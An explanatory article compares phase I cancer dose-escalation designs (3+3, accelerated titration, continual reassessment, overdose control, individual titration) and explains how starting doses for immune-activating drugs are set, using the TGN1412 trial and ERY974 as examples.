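The table shows the average results across all 20 sets of conditions, assuming that every patient stays for three courses. Each patient is classified by their worst toxicity in any course. Simon and colleagues call patients with at most mild toxicity "undertreated". The last column divides the fall in the number of undertreated patients by the rise in grade 3–4 cases, both measured against design 1.

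| Design | Patients per trial | At most mild toxicity | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Share with grade 3–4 | Undertreated patients spared per extra grade 3–4 case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard) | 39.9 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 18% | – |
| 2 (one patient, 40% steps) | 24.4 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 38% | about 9 |
| 3 (one patient, doubling) | 20.7 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.3 | 53% | about 5 |
| 4 (doubling, any course counts) | 21.2 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 45% | about 9 |

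Design 3 is a worse choice than design 4. It spares about one more patient from undertreatment but adds 1.7 severe cases, 1.1 of them grade 4. Design 2 spares about as many patients from undertreatment per added severe case as design 4, but it doesn't save time if patients are easy to recruit. It needed slightly more cohorts than the standard design because it sometimes raised the dose too far and then had to lower it. Designs 3 and 4 needed substantially fewer cohorts than the standard design.

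All four designs were about equally good at finding the MTD, because they all treat three to six patients per level once toxicity appears.

Simon and colleagues also ran the fast designs without intrapatient escalation. Comparing the two sets of results shows how much each part of design 4 contributes:

| Change, added in this order | Fewer undertreated patients | Extra grade 3–4 cases |
|---|---|---|
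| One patient per level instead of three | 13.0 | 0 |
| Doubling the dose, with any course counting | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Raising the dose of patients already in the trial | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Most of the benefit comes from the smaller cohorts, which added no severe toxicity on average. Intrapatient escalation looks like the worst trade-off in this table, but its main purpose is to give the first few patients a chance at a dose that might work, and the number of undertreated patients measures only part of that benefit.

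"Undertreated" is also misleading, because it refers to side effects, not dose. The 24th patient in the simulated trial counts as undertreated because she had at most mild side effects, even though she started at the recommended dose and went up two more levels.

Design 4 has 18.5 fewer undertreated patients per trial than design 1, mainly because it enrols 18.7 fewer patients. It does not move those patients to higher doses, and about 16.5 patients per trial had moderate or worse toxicity in every design. Even if the 18 or 19 people who were not enrolled all got a full dose somewhere else, fewer than one would be expected to respond, because a new drug given alone so seldom shrinks tumours. Design 4 also adds two severe reactions. For the patients' health alone, the benefit and harm are close, and the harm may be greater. The case for design 4 is stronger if it also gets a useful drug to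 later patients sooner, or leaves patients free to join trials of other drugs.

The share of patients with severe toxicity rises from 18% with design 1 to 45% with design 4, although the number per trial rises only from 7.4 to 9.4. The share also matters, especially to someone deciding whether to join. If a hospital has 400 patients willing to enter such trials, it can test ten drugs with design 1 and expect 74 severe cases, or test 19 drugs with design 4 and expect about 177. The real figures would probably be lower, since many patients leave after one or two courses when their cancer grows.

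### Steep and cumulative toxicity

The increase in grade 4 cases varied widely between drugs. With designs 2 and 4, it was no more than one case per trial in 12 of the 20 sets of conditions. It was more than three in three sets, based on trials of pyrazine diazohydroxide, cyclopentenylcytosine and 9-aminocamptothecin. In all three, toxicity increased very steeply with dose. Judging by the fitted thresholds, a dose 34% to 44% higher was enough to take a patient from the verge of moderate toxicity to the verge of grade 4. Doubling the dose can skip that range, so the moderate side effects that should end the fast phase may never appear. For chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide, the same change took a dose about 12 times higher, so under design 4 moderate side effects could appear well before grade 4 ones.

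Cumulative toxicity is another problem, because raising a patient's dose makes the build-up worse. The three trials that showed it were among the six with the most grade 4 cases even under the standard design. With the highest value of α in the set, 0.56, a patient who gets the same dose three times has as much toxicity in the third course as a single dose 2.1 times as large would cause. If her dose doubles each time, the third course is equivalent to 5.7 times her first dose, compared with four times without any build-up. Simon and colleagues advised special caution when animal tests suggest that a drug's toxicity builds up, and found the versions without intrapatient escalation particularly attractive for such drugs.

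Dancey and colleagues used these results to advise when to use the method. It suits a new formulation of a familiar drug, an antibody with little toxicity in animals, or a drug whose starting dose is very low because results differed between animal species. It is less suitable if toxicity rises steeply with dose or is irreversible, or if test animals died for unexplained reasons. If patients are likely to react very differently to the same dose, they recommend more patients per dose level, since one patient's reaction is a poor guide to another's. They recommend smaller dose steps if a small increase could turn mild toxicity into severe toxicity.

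### What happened in real trials

Simon and colleagues hoped to sponsor trials that would test the designs prospectively, but the evidence from practice comes from reviews of trials in which the doctors chose the design.

Dancey and colleagues found 36 published trials, with 911 patients, that had used accelerated titration. The median trial enrolled 22 patients, close to the median of 19 in the simulations of design 4, and treated five of them in the fast phase. During that phase, only four trials went above their eventual recommended dose, and one patient died of toxicity.

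Over the full course of the trials, though, 13 of the 911 patients (1.4%) died of known or suspected toxicity. Dancey and colleagues cite a large review of phase I trials that found a rate of 0.5%, which would have meant four or five deaths here. The difference may be due to the drugs, since that review also covered vaccines and approved medicines. But Dancey and colleagues acknowledge that a fast start may have led some trials to treat more patients above the recommended dose later on, which may have contributed to the deaths.

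The doctors running these trials often didn't use the full method. Almost half the trials didn't allow intrapatient escalation. Many used steps of 15% to 30% instead of 40% after the fast phase, or ended that phase at the first toxicity of any kind. Dancey and colleagues also say that investigators often chose a much lower starting dose than they would have used with the standard design. That loses part of the saving, because the trial then has to raise the dose further.

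*"Classical 3 + 3 design" versus "accelerated titration designs"* (Penel, Isambert and colleagues, 2009) compared the two approaches across 270 cancer trials published between 1997 and 2008. About one in ten used accelerated titration. In those trials, 46% of patients received less than the recommended dose, compared with 56% in the 3+3 trials. The accelerated trials also tested more dose levels, seven compared with five. But they didn't enrol fewer patients or recruit them faster, and the treatments weren't more effective.

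Part of the reason is that the real standard trials were already short. If a trial has five dose levels and three or four are below the recommended dose, treating one patient at each of those levels instead of three reduces enrollment by six to eight patients at most. The extra patients that real trials tend to add at the recommended dose can easily cancel out that reduction. The simulated standard trials were much longer, averaging more than 55 patients in six of the 20 sets of conditions.

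Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues (2012), in *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials*, looked at 84 first-in-human trials of targeted drugs that had reached an MTD. Of these, 41 used the 3+3 design and 35 used accelerated titration. Every type of design treated an average of between 19 and 23 patients below the MTD. The average number treated above it was also similar, at nine for 3+3 and ten for accelerated titration. Only 20 of the 84 reports gave the trial's duration, so Le Tourneau and colleagues couldn't compare speed.

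The accelerated trials had to escalate further, however, because their MTD was on average 22 times the starting dose, compared with nine times in the 3+3 trials. On the standard ladder, a 22-fold increase takes at least three more levels than a nine-fold increase, or nine more patients. Accelerated titration may therefore have reduced enrollment by roughly nine patients per trial, about half the reduction the simulations predicted. This estimate is rough because a few trials with very large escalations can raise the average.

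Le Tourneau and colleagues think the gap arose because doctors choose a fast design when animal tests suggest a wide margin between the effective dose and the harmful dose, and a cautious design when the margin looks narrow. This confounds both reviews. Drugs with wide margins need longer escalations, which adds low-dose patients to the accelerated trials and can make the method look less efficient than it is. These drugs are also less likely to harm patients during escalation, which can make the method look safer than it is. The ten-point difference that Penel and colleagues found may therefore understate the benefit, and the similar numbers of patients treated above the MTD don't show that fast escalation would be as safe for a drug with a narrow margin.

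Koyfman's Yale medical thesis, *The Effects of Novel Design Strategies on the Risks and Benefits* (2006), examined the parts of accelerated titration separately in 149 trials of chemotherapy drugs with 4,532 patients. Toxicity was no higher in trials that put fewer than three patients on some dose levels or in trials that allowed intrapatient escalation. It was higher in trials with aggressive dose increases, where severe blood toxicity affected 17% of patients, compared with 10% in other trials, and other severe toxicity affected 17%, compared with 13%. Response rates were no higher, and none of these features was associated with smaller trials.

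In these results, as in the simulations, bigger steps brought more toxicity and smaller cohorts didn't. The extra toxicity is hard to explain by doctors saving bigger steps for safer drugs, since that should have lowered it. The lack of visible harm from intrapatient escalation is weaker evidence, because only 22% of the trials allowed it, and even in those, few patients may have stayed long enough to get a higher dose.

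### Accelerated titration today

Regulators have sometimes insisted on accelerated titration. In 2012 the FDA rejected a model-based design, in which a statistical formula picks each dose, for the first trial of a cancer drug called OVI-117. *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* (2015) reports that the FDA instead allowed one patient per dose level until the first moderate side effect that might be due to the drug. The trial then needed at least three patients per level, including the level where the side effect had occurred. Each step could at most double the dose before that side effect and raise it by at most 50% afterward.

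This version is more cautious than Simon and colleagues' design 4, which waits for a second moderate side effect, but it still depends on a low starting dose. In simulations of accelerated titration where the starting dose equaled the MTD, nearly half the patients had a dose-limiting toxicity.

Accelerated titration worked much as intended in a recent trial of rogocekib, a drug that interferes with how cancer cells process RNA. Sato, Katsuya and colleagues (2026), in *Phase I Study of Rogocekib*, tested 10, 20, 40 and 70 mg twice a week in one patient each, then used the 3+3 design at 105, 140 and 175 mg. One of the first three patients at 175 mg became severely dehydrated after a single dose. The standard rule would have put three more people on 175 mg, but the safety committee put them on 140 mg instead, and that became the MTD. Only seven patients in the escalation had received less than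 140 mg. The standard dose steps, starting from the same 10 mg, would have put 21 patients on seven levels below 140 mg.

The only patient on 40 mg, a 77-year-old woman with ovarian cancer, was one of three people in the trial whose tumours shrank substantially. Her dose was less than a third of the MTD, but her peak blood level after the first dose was higher than that of the only patient on 70 mg. At 939 nanograms per millilitre, it was also higher than the average of 763 among patients on 140 mg, although her total exposure over the day was lower than theirs. With one patient per dose level, doctors can't tell how much of a result is due to the dose and how much to the patient.

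Two patients died, and Sato and colleagues couldn't rule out that the drug contributed. One, on 140 mg, died of an infection on day 46, after the 28-day period in which the trial counted dose-limiting toxicities. The other developed a bleeding ulcer and organ failure within eight days of starting 105 mg. This patient belonged to a later group in which the trial didn't count dose-limiting toxicities. Neither death therefore affected the official MTD. Treating more patients at 10 to 70 mg would probably not have given warning of either death. Twelve people had already taken 105 mg or more during the escalation, and none had developed an ulcer.

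Of the 46 patients treated, 30 joined after the escalation, in three groups that received different doses or schedules. Sato and colleagues still couldn't choose one recommended dose. When a trial enrolls most of its patients to compare doses, needing 14 fewer during escalation has less effect on its overall size, though it still matters to those 14 people.

Other trials set a dose in advance at which the fast phase must stop. *Protocol of a first-in-human clinical trial* describes a study of CC-3, an antibody for bowel cancer that directs immune cells to the tumour. The trial starts at 50 micrograms with one patient per level and switches to the 3+3 design after a moderate side effect, or at 800 micrograms even if nobody has had one. The safety committee can also end the fast phase earlier. The preset dose guards against a drug whose first side effects are severe, as long as that dose is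 low enough.

Accelerated titration now appears to be rare among cancer trials as a whole. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) surveyed 218 dose escalations published between 2020 and 2022 and classed six (2.8%) as titration designs and 161 (74%) as 3+3. The titration count may miss some trials that started with single patients and then switched to 3+3, since these fit both labels. Le Tourneau and colleagues' 42% share isn't comparable because they included only first-in-human trials of single targeted drugs, where the safe dose is most uncertain.

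Dancey and colleagues blamed the method's limited use on investigators' conservatism. Another reason is that many trials have little to gain from it. Half the escalations that Li and colleagues surveyed had only two or three dose levels. In a trial with three levels, single-patient cohorts would spare four people at most.

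## Can a rule weigh too little against too much?

The 3+3 rule and accelerated titration both move patients along a series of doses based mainly on the latest few results. Other designs use every result so far to model how toxicity rises with dose, then calculate each dose from that model. Some of them also assign a penalty to each kind of error, so the trial team has to decide how much worse an overdose is than an underdose.

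### The continual reassessment method

The best-known of these designs comes from O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher (1990), in *Continual reassessment method*. They argued that a first cancer trial doesn't need the whole curve relating dose to toxicity. It needs the dose that has a chosen rate of dose-limiting toxicity, and it should treat patients as close to that dose as the current evidence allows. The method has four steps:

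- The team chooses a target rate of toxicity and guesses the rate at each dose level.
- After each patient, a computer revises the whole curve with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities.
- The next patient gets the dose whose estimated rate is now closest to the target.
- The trial ends after a set number of patients, or when the recommended dose stops changing.

One common version raises all the guessed toxicity rates to the same unknown power, so changing that one number moves the whole curve up or down. Suppose the guesses for five dose levels are 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 50%, and the target is 20%. For simplicity, let the power be 0.5, 1 or 2, with equal probability. At the third level, these powers give rates of 45%, 20% and 4%. The average is 23%, closer to the target than at any other level, so the first patient gets the third dose. If she has a dose-limiting toxicity,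 the next patient gets the second dose. If she doesn't, the estimate for the third dose falls only to 19%, and the next patient gets the same dose. The trial moves up to the fourth dose after three patients in a row without toxicity.

Early critics thought the method was too bold because the first person ever to take the drug could start near the expected limit, based on a guess from animal data, and later patients could skip untested doses. In the 1990s statisticians produced more cautious versions, which start at the lowest dose, go up one level at a time and often treat patients in small groups. These restrictions bring back much of the slow escalation that the method could have avoided.

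### Pricing an overdose

The original method also gives equal weight to doses that are too high and too low. It chooses the average of current belief about the limit, which minimises the expected squared error, so a dose 20 mg too high counts the same as one 20 mg too low (Bartroff and Lai, 2011, *Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*). Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998) proposed escalation with overdose control in *Cancer phase I clinical trials* to give overdoses more weight.

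Their rule sets a number a between 0 and 1. If the true limit is L and the dose is x, the cost of the error is:

- a × (L − x) if the dose is below the limit
- (1 − a) × (x − L) if the dose is above it

Raising the dose by 1 mg reduces the loss by *a* if the dose is still below the limit and increases it by 1 − *a* if the dose is already above it. If *p* is the probability that the dose is above the limit, the increase is worthwhile as long as *a*(1 − *p*) > (1 − *a*)*p*, which simplifies to *p* < *a*. The best dose is therefore the one with probability *a* of being too high, which is the *a*-quantile of the current probability distribution for the limit.

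Suppose doctors think the limit is equally likely to be 40, 60, 80, 100 or 120 mg. The lower quartile is 60 mg and the median is 80 mg. The table gives the average loss for each dose.

| Dose | Average cost, a = 0.25 | Average cost, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 mg | 10 | 20 |
| 60 mg | 9 | 14 |
| 80 mg | 12 | 12 |
| 100 mg | 19 | 14 |

With a = 0.5, the rule weighs an overdose the same as an underdose of equal size, and it gives 80 mg. With a = 0.25, it weighs the overdose three times as heavily and gives 60 mg. With a = 0.1, it weighs the overdose nine times as heavily and gives 40 mg. The choice of a matters most early in a trial, because the quartile (a = 0.25) and the median (a = 0.5) move closer together as results accumulate and belief about the limit narrows.

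When the team defines the limit, it sets a target for the share of patients who will have a dose-limiting toxicity, and this target is separate from the number a. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010) also acknowledge in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* that the protection is only as good as the current belief about the limit. If the true limit is close to the starting dose and the trial began with a vague belief, it takes many patients to correct the error.

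A low value of a doesn't guarantee small steps either. Tighiouart and Rogatko describe a 1999 trial of the cancer drug R115777 that started at 60 mg per square metre of body surface. The statisticians assumed that the limit was equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 600 mg, and set a at 0.3. In their model, one patient who tolerates the starting dose gives no information about where in that range the limit lies. So unless the trial capped the size of each step, the formula would allow the second patient 222 mg, almost four times the starting dose. After 33 patients the recommended dose was 328 mg, but the 95% interval for the limit still ran from about 160 to 536 mg.

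### Who should set the ratio?

In *FDA and Innovative Designs*, Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues let clinicians choose *a* based on how much overdosing worries them. In practice, trials of very different drugs have used 0.25, which suggests that trial teams often follow convention. *Comparison between continuous and discrete doses using Escalation With Overdose Control* (2017) describes two of the suggested settings, one that fixes *a* at 0.25 and one that raises it from 0.25 to 0.5 during the trial.

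The quantile rule already accounts for the usual reason for raising a, which is that uncertainty falls as the trial goes on and makes a large overdose less likely. As belief narrows, the recommended dose moves towards the median even if a stays fixed. Raising a also reduces the weight on overdosing relative to underdosing, from three to one at the start to one to one at the end. A 20 mg overdose then counts for less in the last patient than in the first, though it does the same harm. Bartroff and Lai also found that the increase in a can outweigh the latest patient's result, so that the dose goes up straight after a toxicity.

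They prefer to account for later patients explicitly. Their design adds the penalty for the current patient to a weighted penalty for the next one, who benefits from what the current dose reveals. They simulated trials of 24 patients, based on an earlier trial of the chemotherapy drug 5-fluorouracil. Under the continual reassessment method, 56% of patients received doses above the limit, compared with 37% under overdose control with a rising value of a. When the next patient's penalty counted four times as much as the current patient's, their design reduced this to 27% and estimated the limit slightly better than overdose control did. However, in about 14% of its steps, the design raised the dose after a toxicity or lowered it after a safe result, which doctors may not accept.

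The penalty also depends on what the rule measures. Milligrams are a poor measure of harm, because 20 mg too much may add a little toxicity or a lot. Bartroff and Lai suggest that the penalty for an underdose should ideally be the lost chance of a response. If a targeted drug works fully at a quarter of the limit, that penalty is zero unless the dose falls below that level. A rule that penalizes every milligram below the limit then pushes patients towards more toxicity with no added benefit.

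Suppose that, for a drug that does need a high dose, going from half the limit to the limit adds two percentage points to the chance of a response, and going from the limit to one and a half times the limit adds 20 points to the chance of a dose-limiting toxicity. By a rough calculation that ignores the rise in toxicity below the limit, a ratio of three to one is right only if one response is worth about 3.3 dose-limiting toxicities. People with the disease can judge that better than statisticians can, but one patient can't settle it alone, because her result affects the doses that others get. The trial team could sensibly set the ratio with patient advisers before the trial, explain it in the protocol, and let the regulator challenge it.

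### Eleven designs compared

Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*, simulated eleven designs with a target toxicity rate of about 20%. The correct dose was always the third level, two steps above the start. The next level up harmed 34%, 42% or 71% of patients, depending on which of three toxicity curves they used. The table shows five of the designs on the 42% curve, with approximate numbers of patients in brackets.

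| Design | Patients per trial | Trials choosing the correct dose | Patients below it | Patients above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 14 | 49% | 49% (7) | 23% (3) |
| 5+5 (same idea, groups of five) | 26 | 58% | 47% (12) | 21% (5) |
| Simple accelerated titration | 8 | 36% | 30% (2) | 47% (4) |
| Continual reassessment | 24 | 74% | 43% (10) | 15% (4) |
| Overdose control | 24 | 57% | 23% (6) | 30% (7) |

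The continual reassessment method was the most accurate design on this curve. Part of its advantage over 3+3 came from having more patients, but it was also more accurate than 5+5, which had slightly more patients than it did. It treated a smaller share of its patients below the correct dose than 3+3 did, but a larger number, because it enrolled more patients.

Accelerated titration does badly here partly because of how it was tested. This version treats one patient at a time until someone has a dose-limiting toxicity, ignoring the moderate side effects that would end the fast phase in Simon and colleagues' designs. The starting dose is also so close to the limit that escalating faster has little benefit. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues reran the steepest curve from a starting dose about 27 times below the limit. The typical 3+3 trial then treated 21 patients, about 15 of them below the correct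 dose. The continual reassessment method treated up to 30, about 18 of them below it. Accelerated titration treated nine, about five of them below it, and still chose the correct dose 63% of the time, compared with 68% for 3+3 and 75% for continual reassessment. A model that may not skip dose levels therefore improves the later part of a long escalation but does little to shorten the early part.

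Oddly, more patients received overdoses under overdose control than under continual reassessment on all three curves. Bartroff and Lai found the opposite, as did Chu, Lin and Shih in a 2009 comparison cited by Tighiouart and Rogatko. The restrictions on each method may explain the disagreement. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues didn't allow continual reassessment to skip untested doses, while Bartroff and Lai allowed it to choose any dose in the range. If so, a cap on step size can protect patients as much as a penalty for overdoses does.

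### The FDA and OVI-117

In 2012, the FDA turned down a model-based design called escalation with overdose control for the first trial of OVI-117. Rogatko and colleagues, who include one of the method's inventors, call the decision a missed opportunity but don't report the FDA's reasons. They knew of 20 published articles on trials that had used the method.

To show the decision's drawbacks, they simulated both methods with doses scaled from 0 to 1 and a true limit of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.7. Overdose control, with a = 0.25 and 30 patients per trial, always gave a larger share of patients a dose within 15% of the limit. It also estimated the limit better when the limit was high. The safety results mostly favour the FDA's choice. Accelerated titration usually caused dose-limiting toxicity in 10% to 25% of patients, while overdose control caused it in slightly less than its target of 33%. Accelerated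 titration was clearly more dangerous only when its starting dose was already at the limit.

The set-up also put accelerated titration at a disadvantage. Even at the lowest dose, the simulated drugs caused moderate or worse side effects in 20%, 50% or 80% of patients, so the fast phase usually ended almost immediately. A trial that starts at 0.01 and then rises in 50% steps needs ten more levels, or 30 patients, to reach a limit of 0.5. Few first trials start at a dose so far below the limit that also causes side effects so often.

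Overdose control started from the assumption that every possible limit was equally likely, so its second patient would get 0.25. If the limit is 0.1, that dose is two and a half times the limit. The FDA's version allowed the dose to double at most. A regulator could reasonably want such a cap for a drug no human had taken, though the team could have added one to overdose control without giving up the model.

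Regulators have since become more open to other designs. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that authors from the FDA and the American Society of Clinical Oncology had urged companies to use modern trial designs. That doesn't answer the complaint about OVI-117. The 3+3 design was also still the usual choice for first-in-human cancer trials in 2025, according to AACR's *Key Considerations for Improving Dosage Optimization in Oncology* (2025).

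### One dose for everyone

All these designs are meant to find a single dose, which some critics think is the wrong goal. Norris (2017), in *Dose Titration Algorithm Tuning (DTAT)*, argued that each patient's own maximum tolerated dose should replace a single maximum for all patients. The single limit is only one point in the spread of individual limits.

Norris (2025), in *Dose-Escalation Trial Protocols That Extend Naturally to Admit Titration*, gives an example of such a spread, which he calls biologically modest. About two-thirds of patients have limits between 0.67 and 1.5 times the median. A third of patients can't tolerate a dose of 0.84 times the median, but half of all patients could take at least 19% more than that, and one in ten could take twice as much. No weighting of overdosing against undertreatment fixes this, because a lower dose spares some patients only by undertreating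 others.

An average toxicity rate can hide the fact that some patients are getting too much of a drug and others too little. Tighiouart and Rogatko ran a trial of ABR-217620, which joins part of an antibody to a modified bacterial toxin, and adjusted each dose to the patient's existing antibodies against the toxin. Six of the 39 patients (15%) had a dose-limiting toxicity, which was below the 20% target. But four of the six were among the 11 patients with kidney cancer, a rate of 36%. Only two of the other 28 patients had one, and the analysis suggested that this group had received too little. With so few patients, the difference between cancer types could be due to chance. *Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data* (2025) takes individual dosing further by adjusting doses to how much drug each patient's body absorbs and retains.

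Norris would go further still and let doctors raise or lower each patient's dose based on how that patient responds. His 2025 paper tries to make this easier by starting from the familiar 3+3 rule. He ranks every possible set of results by how safe it makes the drug look, and requires that safer-looking results never lead to a lower dose.

Norris finds that the 3+3 rule breaks this requirement. If two doses each cause one toxicity in six patients, the rule recommends the higher dose. If the lower dose causes none and the higher dose causes two in six, it recommends the lower one. Norris regards the second set of results as safer, since a toxicity at a low dose is more alarming than one at a high dose. The rule is still defensible here, because the higher dose's own results are better with one toxicity in six than with two.

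The two protocols that Norris derives from 3+3 are very cautious. He simulated 1,000 trials of 40 patients each, with three doses that 5%, 20% and 50% of patients couldn't tolerate. His protocols recommended no dose in 43% and 46% of trials, compared with 3% for 3+3. They recommended the middle dose in about 9% of trials, compared with 56% for 3+3. A method meant to prevent undertreatment would have abandoned the drug in nearly half of the trials, although only one patient in 20 couldn't tolerate the lowest dose. Norris presents the simulation as a test of feasibility and leaves the study of benefits to individual patients for later work.

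Individual titration also takes time. A patient who starts on a low dose spends her first weeks below the highest dose she can tolerate, and may leave the trial before she reaches it. Titration suits drugs whose side effects appear quickly and whose patients stay on treatment for months.

### A fast start with a priced finish

*TWICEBEE* (Bi, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) combines individual titration with explicit penalties in a design for repeated infusions of CAR T-cells, immune cells engineered to attack a tumour. In the brain-tumour trial that prompted the design, toxicity was worst after the first infusion and then declined, so a patient might safely take a higher dose later. The design therefore looks for a separate dose limit for each treatment cycle.

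In the first stage, every patient starts at the same dose and goes up one level per cycle. This stage ends when any patient has a dose-limiting toxicity or when a set number of patients have joined. The second stage chooses doses to minimise an expected penalty. Each point of toxicity below the target rate carries one penalty, and each point above it carries another. The model shares results between doses and cycles, so a toxicity is evidence against higher doses and earlier cycles, and a safe result is evidence for lower doses and later cycles. A patient's next dose is the lower of two recommendations, one based on her own last dose and the other on the doses earlier patients received in the same cycle. After a toxicity, her dose goes down a level.

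In one example run with three dose levels and eight cycles, the first toxicity occurred in the second patient's third cycle and ended the fast stage. The trial stopped enrolling after six patients. The recommended schedule was the lowest dose for cycles 1 to 3, the middle dose for cycles 4 to 7 and the highest for cycle 8. That is a detailed schedule to base on six patients, even if each supplies several results.

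Bi and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulated trials in each of ten scenarios, with at most 12 patients per trial. Their design identified the right dose in three or four of the five cycles and needed fewer patients on average than the three alternatives they tested. Two of those alternatives look for only one or two limits across the whole treatment, so they couldn't have matched a limit that changed more often. Toxicity never rose from one cycle to the next in any scenario, as the design assumes. Bi and colleagues advise against using the design without good clinical evidence for that pattern. If toxicity builds up instead, safe results from early cycles would make later doses look safer than they are.

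## Why do trials of immune-activating drugs start so low?

Developers of drugs that activate the immune system often start trials at the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose they expect to have any effect in humans. Regulators began to recommend this approach after a 2006 trial in London, where a starting dose that had looked very cautious left six healthy men critically ill. Patients may eventually need hundreds or thousands of times the MABEL, so the starting dose largely determines how long the escalation takes.

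### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 was an antibody that stimulated T cells, a type of white blood cell, through a receptor on their surface called CD28. Monkeys had received 50 mg per kilogram without harm. Sims's *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)* explains how the developer, TeGenero, derived a human starting dose from that figure. Scaled for body surface area, the monkey dose corresponds to 16 mg/kg in a person. The usual tenfold safety factor would have allowed 1.6 mg/kg, but TeGenero used a factor of 160 and started at 0.1 mg/kg.

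Six volunteers received that dose and two received a placebo, with 10 minutes between one man's infusion and the next. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the doctors who later treated the men, reports that severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion. Most of the group had therefore received their doses before anyone could have fallen ill. Within 16 hours, all six men given the drug were in a critical condition, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. The drug had set off a cytokine storm, a massive release of the proteins that immune cells use to signal to each other. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

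The monkeys had shown no sign of the reaction because of a species difference that nobody knew about in 2006. According to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, the T cells that drove the reaction in people don't carry CD28 in those monkeys. The monkeys therefore couldn't have the reaction, so a safety factor based on tests in them was of little use.

A British expert group then recommended that researchers take a broader approach to calculating doses and give new drugs to volunteers one after another, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*. The group calculated that TGN1412 had occupied about 86% to 91% of the volunteers' CD28 receptors. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* later reported measurements of about 45% to 80% under similar conditions. By either estimate, the first dose was far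 above the lowest dose at which the drug is active.

### How to calculate a MABEL dose

A MABEL calculation starts from human cells in a laboratory. Researchers expose the cells to a range of drug concentrations and measure an effect, such as the killing of tumour cells. They then fit a curve, usually of this form:

share of maximum effect = Cʰ / (Cʰ + EC50ʰ)

Here C is the concentration, EC50 is the concentration that gives half the maximum effect, and h sets how steep the curve is. Researchers choose a small effect, often 10% of the maximum, and find the concentration that produces it, called the EC10. When h = 1, the EC10 is a ninth of the EC50. Researchers then start at the dose predicted to produce a peak blood concentration equal to the EC10.

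Sims calculated a starting dose for TGN1412 in two simple ways. The first uses the concentration at which the mouse antibody it was developed from made human T cells multiply, 0.1 micrograms per millilitre. An adult has about 2,500 millilitres of plasma, so reaching that concentration takes 0.25 mg, or roughly 0.003 mg/kg. The second uses receptor occupancy, which is C / (C + K), where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration that fills half the receptors. For 10% occupancy, C must be a ninth of K, which gives a dose of about 0.001 mg/kg.

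Sims chose the lower figure, a hundredth of the 0.1 mg/kg the volunteers received. If each step had tripled the dose, the trial would have taken about four steps to reach 0.1 mg/kg, with several chances to detect a reaction on the way. Sims also pointed out that a low start doesn't remove the danger, because the doses eventually reach the active range. One suggested precaution was to split a dose over three days, giving 10%, then 30%, then 60%.

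*Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* (Komatsu, Kayukawa and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the starting dose depends on what researchers measure. ERY974 is a CD3 bispecific, an antibody with one arm that binds to CD3, which helps activate T cells, and another that binds to a protein on tumour cells. The drug holds the two cells together, and the T cell kills the tumour cell.

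The team compared three tumour cell lines and chose the most sensitive. They then tested the drug on that line with immune cells from ten donors, measuring tumour killing, T cell activation and cytokine release. Of these effects, killing required the least drug, with an average EC10 of 0.077 nanograms per millilitre. This gave a starting dose of 4.9 nanograms per kilogram.

Filling 10% of the tumour receptors would have taken about 300 times that concentration, and filling 10% of the CD3 receptors about 40,000 times. Scaling up the dose proportionally gives a starting dose of about 0.2 mg/kg for 10% CD3 occupancy, some 20 times the dose that raised monkeys' temperature and made them almost stop eating. A level of occupancy that seems modest could therefore be very dangerous for this kind of drug.

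Unlike TGN1412, ERY974 acted on monkey cells much as it did on human ones. The highest dose that caused no harm in monkeys, with a tenfold safety factor, gave a human starting dose of 3.2 nanograms per kilogram. This was close to the MABEL figure, and the trial started at 3 nanograms per kilogram.

### Why sensitive tests lower the dose

The starting dose is proportional to the concentration that researchers pick, so a test that detects an effect at a tenth of the concentration lowers the starting dose tenfold. When a team runs several tests and uses the lowest concentration, adding another test can lower the dose but can't raise it.

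The lowest concentration with a detectable effect may also be far below one that is useful or harmful. For ImmTAC-gp100, a drug that directs T cells to melanoma cells, researchers set the MABEL at 1 picomolar, the lowest concentration tested that had a detectable effect. Killing peaked at 100 to 1,000 times that concentration, according to *An approved in vitro approach to preclinical safety and efficacy evaluation*. Closing that gap would take about four to six threefold steps.

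The most sensitive lab test often measures the effect doctors want, such as killing tumour cells. ISB 2001, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, reached half its maximum killing of one tumour cell line at 2.2 picomolar. Carretero-Iglesia, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *ISB 2001 trispecific T cell engager shows strong tumor cytotoxicity* that cytokine release reached half its maximum only at 66 to 356 picomolar, 30 to 160 times that concentration. A starting dose based on killing therefore includes a margin against cytokine release before anyone adds a safety factor, but tests on cells in a dish can't show how large that margin is in a patient.

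Researchers also choose the size of effect that counts as minimal. *Translational PK/PD and the first-in-human dose selection of a PD1/IL15* calculates concentrations for 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of the maximum effect, and describes even the 50% figure as conservative. On a curve with h = 1, going from 10% to 50% raises the starting dose ninefold, which saves two threefold steps.

### Where the cautious rule helps and where it wastes steps

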